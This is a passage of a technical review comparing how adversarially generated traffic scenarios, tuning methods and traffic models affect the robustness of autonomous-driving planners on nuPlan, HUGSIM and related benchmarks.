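| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 20.9% | 15.9% | 37.4% | 28.9% |
| *From Attacks to Curricula* | 18.7% | 11.8% | 40.3% | 31.4% |
| *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, SparseDrive | 0.094% | 0.088% | 28.0% | 12.2% |
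| The same study, DiffusionDrive | 0.079% | 0.071% | 37.5% | 19.2% |

None of these planners got worse in ordinary traffic by these measures. For some, this may be because they were not very good to begin with. A planner that crashes in about a fifth of ordinary scenarios can improve in every kind of traffic at once. A trade-off appears only when no such easy gains are left, and STRIVE's planner was closer to that point after its first grid search.

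*World Models as Adversaries* started from a stronger planner, and the trade-off is visible there. During training, one or two vehicles attack the planner in each scene, and CVaR gives extra weight to whichever attack leaves the planner further behind its original version. A separate term penalizes the planner if it drives worse than before in normal traffic.

Without that term, the score on ordinary nuPlan scenarios fell to 88.6, from 90.0 before the training. The score on Test14-hard was 80.2 without the term and 80.1 with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs, so protecting ordinary driving had almost no effect on performance in difficult traffic. Training without CVaR left the ordinary score at 90.6, but the score on Test14-hard was 77.4, no better than at the start. The improvement in difficult traffic in this experiment therefore came from CVaR's emphasis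 on the tail.

The strength of the attacks matters as well as their weight. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, generates several possible attacks for each scene and estimates the total reward $\hat{J}_k$ that the planner would earn under attack $k$. It then draws one at random with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(-\hat{J}_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\hat{J}_j/\tau)}$$

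The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly ADV-0 favors more harmful attacks. Suppose three attacks would leave the planner with rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At $\tau = 0.1$, ADV-0 picks the most harmful one 87% of the time, and at $\tau = 5$ it picks all three about equally often. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it always picks the most harmful one.

A temperature of 0.1 worked best in the tests. Much lower values gave worse results, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the planner early in training, and a value of 5 made the attacks too weak to expose its weaknesses consistently. So training only against the worst case can be counterproductive even for a developer who cares mainly about dangerous scenarios. Training with ADV-0 at 0.1 also helped against attacks from an earlier generator, CAT. The crash rate under those attacks was 27.1%, compared with 36.8% after training on recorded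 traffic alone.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* sets the weight explicitly by adding 50 scenes aimed at one planner and repeating them until they make up about 13.6% of the training data. It tests dangerous scenarios in a closed-loop simulation with photorealistic images, but its test of ordinary driving is open-loop, so the nearly unchanged collision rates in that test are only limited evidence about ordinary driving. The average distance between SparseDrive's proposed paths and the human driver's also rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.67 meters.

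The same study also trained SparseDrive in the same way on 50 scenes with scripted obstacles and oncoming cars. The collision rate fell only to 17.9% in the dangerous test and rose from 0.094% to 0.116% in ordinary driving. The scripted scenes therefore improved safety in the dangerous test less than the same number of other dangerous scenes did, and they may have made ordinary driving slightly less safe. A developer who finds a poor trade-off may need to change the scenarios rather than their weight.

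## Do tuned settings hold up on other scenarios and benchmarks?

A better setting is only useful if the improvement carries over to traffic that the tuning scenarios did not contain. Rempe and colleagues tested their retuned planner on scenes from the nuScenes test set, but they used STRIVE to generate the dangerous scenarios for both tuning and testing. The chosen setting could therefore be good at handling STRIVE's scenarios without being much safer in other dangerous scenarios.

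### Tuning with two generators

In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, the researchers ran the grid search for their PDM planner twice. One search used scenarios from their own generator, which plans backwards from the impact, and the other used scenarios from an adapted version of STRIVE. The table shows the collision rates:

| Collision type | Default setting | Tuned on the adapted STRIVE | Tuned on the paper's own generator |
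|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 8.1% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Opposite direction | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.0% |
| Rear-end | 72.6% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Junction crossing | 14.9% | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Left turn across path | 27.8% | 20.9% | 20.8% |
| Plain average | 33.4% | 30.4% | 30.5% |

The two tuned settings differ by at most 0.6 percentage points for any collision type. Almost half of the total improvement comes from left turns, while lane changes get slightly worse under both settings.

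This is mildly encouraging, because the two sets of tuning scenarios differed. According to the paper, the adapted STRIVE's attackers are overly aggressive and often hit the ego vehicle earlier than requested. The resulting settings also differed, since one made the planner change lanes more often. However, the generators are not independent, because both start from nuScenes recordings and both appear to have learned from the collisions in COLLIDE.

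It is also unclear which scenarios the table covers. In a separate test in the paper, the PDM planner collided in 39% of left turns from the paper's own generator and 11% of those from the adapted STRIVE. The 27.8% in the table matches neither, so the table probably covers a third set, perhaps collisions from COLLIDE. A third set would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't show how much better a setting looks on scenarios from the generator used to tune it.

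*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trained planners on dangerous scenarios from different generators and tested each planner on the other generators' scenarios too. These learned planners tended to do best against the attacks they had trained on. For example, the planner trained with CAT had the lowest collision rate in CAT's scenarios. The planner trained with the paper's own generator, SAGE, completed the largest share of its route in every set of attacks and also did best under log replay. SAGE exposes the planner to attacks of widely varying strength, which may keep it from specializing in one kind.

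A rule-based planner with a few parameters can't specialize as much, which may be why the two PDM settings gave such similar results. Without results for ordinary traffic, though, the PDM experiment would not show whether a setting avoids collisions by braking or swerving needlessly.

### Sixteen planners on ordinary and hard scenarios

Look tested tuned planners on ordinary and difficult traffic. Its sixteen textbook planners combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing the motion along it. For nuPlan, Look tuned each planner by random search on 84 training scenarios, using the official score under log replay.

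The best of them on nuPlan was a lattice planner that follows the centerline of the route. It samples smooth trajectories with different sideways offsets, durations and final speeds, and takes the cheapest one that doesn't collide. The table compares it with PDM-Closed and with a planner that did better in a later test:

| | Val14, log replay | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, log replay | Test14-hard, reactive |
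|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Route centerline with lattice | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Hybrid A* with optimization | 81.6 | 84.0 | 65.6 | 72.9 |

The lattice planner scored slightly lower than PDM-Closed on the ordinary scenarios of Val14 and clearly higher on Test14-hard. For the last column, Look's abstract gives PDM-Closed 76.1 instead of 75.2. That may be the score of PDM-Hybrid, a partly learned variant of PDM-Closed, for which *nuPlan-R* lists 76.07. The lattice planner leads by at least three points with either figure.

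Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, created Test14-hard by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 with the lowest scores in each type. This selection puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, so the results don't establish that the lattice planner gives up a little ordinary performance for robustness.

This can distort a comparison considerably. Suppose planners A and B each fail in 10 of 100 scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer keeps the 20 scenarios in which A scored lowest, they include all ten of A's failures but, on average, only two of B's. A then fails in 50% of the selected scenarios and B in an average of 10%, although the two planners fail equally often across all 100.

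The real effect is smaller, because the scenarios are also hard for other planners. From Val14 to Test14-hard, the lattice planner lost 15 points under log replay and 11 in reactive traffic, while PDM-Closed lost 28 and 17. Selection probably accounts for some of PDM-Closed's larger loss, but these figures don't show how much. A fairer test would also run PDM-Closed on the lattice planner's 20 worst scenarios of each type.

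A developer can also choose difficult scenarios without running any planner. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* picked 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings by features such as how many other vehicles' paths crossed the ego vehicle's, how sharply the human driver steered or accelerated, and how long the time to collision stayed below three seconds. PDM-Closed scored 24 out of 100 on these scenes and 64 on 1,000 random ones. The selection favors scenes where the car must turn or change lanes, and PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so much of this gap probably has nothing to do with its setting.

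Val14 has the opposite weakness. The same paper argues that following the lane and checking for collisions is almost enough to solve it, so a better setting has little room to improve the score. PDM-Closed scores lower on interPlan mostly because it gets stuck. It avoided at-fault collisions almost as well there as on Val14 (91% against 98%), but its progress score was only half as high (45 against 90). Comparing only collision rates would miss most of the difference.

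Look's results are also limited evidence about tuning, because the paper gives no scores for the planners before tuning and the lattice planner differs from PDM-Closed in far more than its parameter values. For example, PDM-Closed chooses trajectories using a near copy of nuPlan's grading formula, while Look's planners use their own costs.

### Moving to a photorealistic simulator

Moving a planner to another simulator without retuning it is a harder test of transfer. Look did this with HUGSIM, which reconstructs recorded drives in 3D, renders camera images and adds cars. The planners had no detailed map and relied on UniAD's imperfect perception of those images.

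The settings came from a separate open-loop random search on 120 nuScenes training scenes. The search minimized the distance from the human driver's path plus the collision rate. The planners therefore faced a new simulator, new dangers and the consequences of their own driving all at once.

The lattice planner that led on nuPlan and came closest to the human path on nuScenes scored only 34.9 on HUGSIM. The best planner there scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's learned planner. It uses hybrid A* to search for a path around stationary obstacles that the car can physically follow, and then optimizes the steering and acceleration.

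From Look's published scores, one can calculate how well the benchmarks agree about the sixteen planners. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the planners in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated:

| Benchmarks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Val14 under log replay and Test14-hard in reactive traffic | 0.9 |
| nuScenes, closeness to the human path, and HUGSIM | 0.4 |
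| Val14 under log replay and HUGSIM | 0.1 |

A developer who picked a planner by its Val14 score would have chosen well for Test14-hard but almost at random for HUGSIM. Part of the disagreement between Val14 and HUGSIM is noise, because many HUGSIM scores differ by only a point or two, about the size of their standard errors. The planners also had different settings on nuPlan and HUGSIM, so the last row reflects differences in settings as well as in planners.

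The best planner scored higher than UniAD's planner on scenes from all four datasets. Its lead was 11.9 points on nuScenes, which also supplied the tuning scenes, 12.7 on Waymo and 10.8 on PandaSet. On KITTI-360, where both planners scored low, the lead was 6.5. These leads would not change if both planners' scores fell equally in unfamiliar places.

Some settings did not transfer. For example, the four speed-only planners barely accelerated on HUGSIM with theirs. The same four types of planner scored between 75 and 84 on Val14 with separately tuned weights, so their design doesn't prevent them from making progress.

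One possible cause is the target speed. Without a map to supply speed limits, Look's planners derive the target from the car's current speed, with a tuned minimum. In a recording, the car is often already moving at a normal speed, so the minimum rarely matters. Every HUGSIM run starts at 1 m/s, where the minimum can determine whether the car gets going. Look doesn't test this explanation, but a search can leave a parameter almost arbitrary if scores in the tuning scenarios never depend on it.

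### When slower driving leads to a collision

The effect of the best textbook planner on HUGSIM depended on how the inserted car behaved:

| How the inserted car behaves | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers at the ego vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| Drives in the same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 3.4 |
| Crosses the ego vehicle's path | 37.1 | 22.0 | 8.0 |
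| Comes towards the ego vehicle | 30.3 | 12.5 | 4.1 |
| Stands still | 45.4 | 26.6 | 4.2 |

The scenarios in which a car steers at the ego vehicle are the most similar to STRIVE's attacks, and the textbook planner gained nothing in them. UniAD's forecasts don't predict that such a car will turn, so whether it hits the ego vehicle depends mostly on timing. In the scenarios where the textbook planner lost the most, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the attacker arrived, while the slower textbook planner was still in its path.

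One second after the start, the textbook planner was driving at 2.2 m/s on average and UniAD's planner at 3.5 m/s. This difference fits the idea that STRIVE's search favored faster settings because they help the car get out of an attacker's way. But UniAD's planner also crashed within the first four seconds in 125 of the 436 scenarios, compared with 70 for the textbook planner, so the speed that helps a car escape one kind of danger seems to be a handicap in others.

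Caution alone doesn't explain the textbook planner's better score. It gained 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, but only 4.0 where it was much slower. A setting that only slowed the car would probably not have done as well.

HUGSIM inserts only cars, so it doesn't test how a setting handles additional pedestrians or cyclists. Its score also ignores the direction of travel, so a planner can use the oncoming lane without penalty. Look warns that many scenarios are variants of the same scenes, so the standard errors understate the true uncertainty.

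### What changes when traffic becomes more realistic?

How well a setting works may also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which reacts only to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. *nuPlan-R* replaces IDM with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic, whose vehicles can nudge around other cars, give way at junctions and cut in. With this traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell from 91.6 to 90.6 on a random set of nuPlan scenarios and from 75.2 to 67.3 on Test14-hard.

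Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, made a similar change with a different traffic model, SMART, which predicts every vehicle's next half second of motion from the whole scene. Over eight seconds, SMART's average error relative to recorded traffic is 0.75 meters, compared with 9.6 meters for IDM. With SMART, PDM-Closed's score fell from 93 to 89 on Val14 and from 76 to 74 on Test14-hard.

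Both studies therefore found that IDM traffic makes PDM-Closed look better than it is, but they disagree about where the loss is greatest. They disagree even more about learned planners, as the scores on Test14-hard show:

| | *nuPlan-R*, IDM traffic | *nuPlan-R*, diffusion traffic | Hagedorn and colleagues, IDM traffic | Hagedorn and colleagues, SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 76 | 74 |
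| Plain IDM planner | 62.3 | 57.5 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68 | 63 |
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 | 69 | 64 |

The last row suggests a reason, since a car that repeats the human's drive does very well in the diffusion traffic and poorly in SMART's. *nuPlan-R* generates motion only for the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, while the rest replay their recorded motion. Its traffic may therefore stay close to the original recording, which favors planners that imitate the human driver.

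*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some parts of nuPlan's score measure how closely a planner matches the recorded human drive, so a planner can lose points for driving well in a different way. The paper argues that this partly explains the score changes in both studies, because the human's original drive becomes harder to follow as traffic reacts more.

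*nuPlan-R* also adds two measures that separate outright failures from other weaknesses. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed avoided outright failure, meaning a score of zero, in 81% of scenarios, about the same as PlanTF (79%). But it scored above 0.5 on every core criterion, including safety, comfort and efficiency, in only 47% of scenarios, compared with 67% for PlanTF.

More realistic traffic can also reveal a weakness that doesn't appear with IDM traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues tested lane-change scenarios with low, medium and high traffic density. PDM-Closed scored about 62 at every density when IDM controlled the other cars. When SMART controlled them, it scored 62, 54 and 46 as density increased. Several learned planners declined more abruptly, and two fell from 61 to zero in dense traffic.

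Cautious traffic can also be difficult for a planner. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* ran PDM-Closed on its random scenes with eight kinds of traffic, and the score ranged from 48 to 67. The score was lowest with cautious drivers, because they gave way and blocked the road while PDM-Closed also waited. A generator that only creates attackers would never produce such standoffs.

None of these studies retuned PDM-Closed for the new traffic, so they don't show how much of the loss a different setting could recover. Hallgarten and colleagues describe one case where a fixed setting seems to be at fault. PDM-Closed did worse than the plain IDM planner in interPlan's scenarios with jaywalkers because it checked possible speeds only two seconds ahead. In two scenarios, the pedestrian came within those two seconds too late for the car to avoid them. A longer look-ahead might prevent such collisions,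 but it could also make the planner brake more often for people who never step into the road.

### What would a sound test include?

A developer should start by testing on scenes that were not used in the search, preferably from other roads and recordings. Otherwise, the setting may only suit the layout of a few junctions. The developer also needs a second generator that works differently, to check whether the setting depends on one style of attack. Two generators trained on the same collisions are a weak check. At least one set of scenarios should include difficulties other than attackers, such as a blocked lane or hesitant traffic.

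The new setting also needs a fresh attack of its own. In this invented example, a developer attacks the old and the new setting from the same 500 recorded scenes, with equal computing time, and then runs both settings through all the resulting traffic:

| | Traffic generated against the old setting | Traffic generated against the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, old setting | 27% | 12% |
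| Collision rate, new setting | 13% | 26% |

The new setting is almost as easy to attack as the old one. Under attacks designed for each setting, the old one collides at a rate of 27% and the new one at 26%. This comparison is fair only if the developer counts all 500 scenes, including those in which the attack failed. The new setting halves the collision rate in the first column, but each setting avoids many of the collisions designed for the other. Rempe and colleagues' published comparison has only the first column.

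The developer should report ordinary driving next to these results, including progress and comfort as well as collisions, ideally with more than one model of traffic. Comparing settings in ordinary driving takes many scenarios. Suppose two settings have true collision rates of 4.6% and 6.0% in ordinary traffic, as in STRIVE. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 4,000 scenarios per setting if each setting ran on different ones. If both settings ran on the same scenarios and their outcomes differed in only 3% of them, about 1,200 would be enough, roughly the size of Val14.
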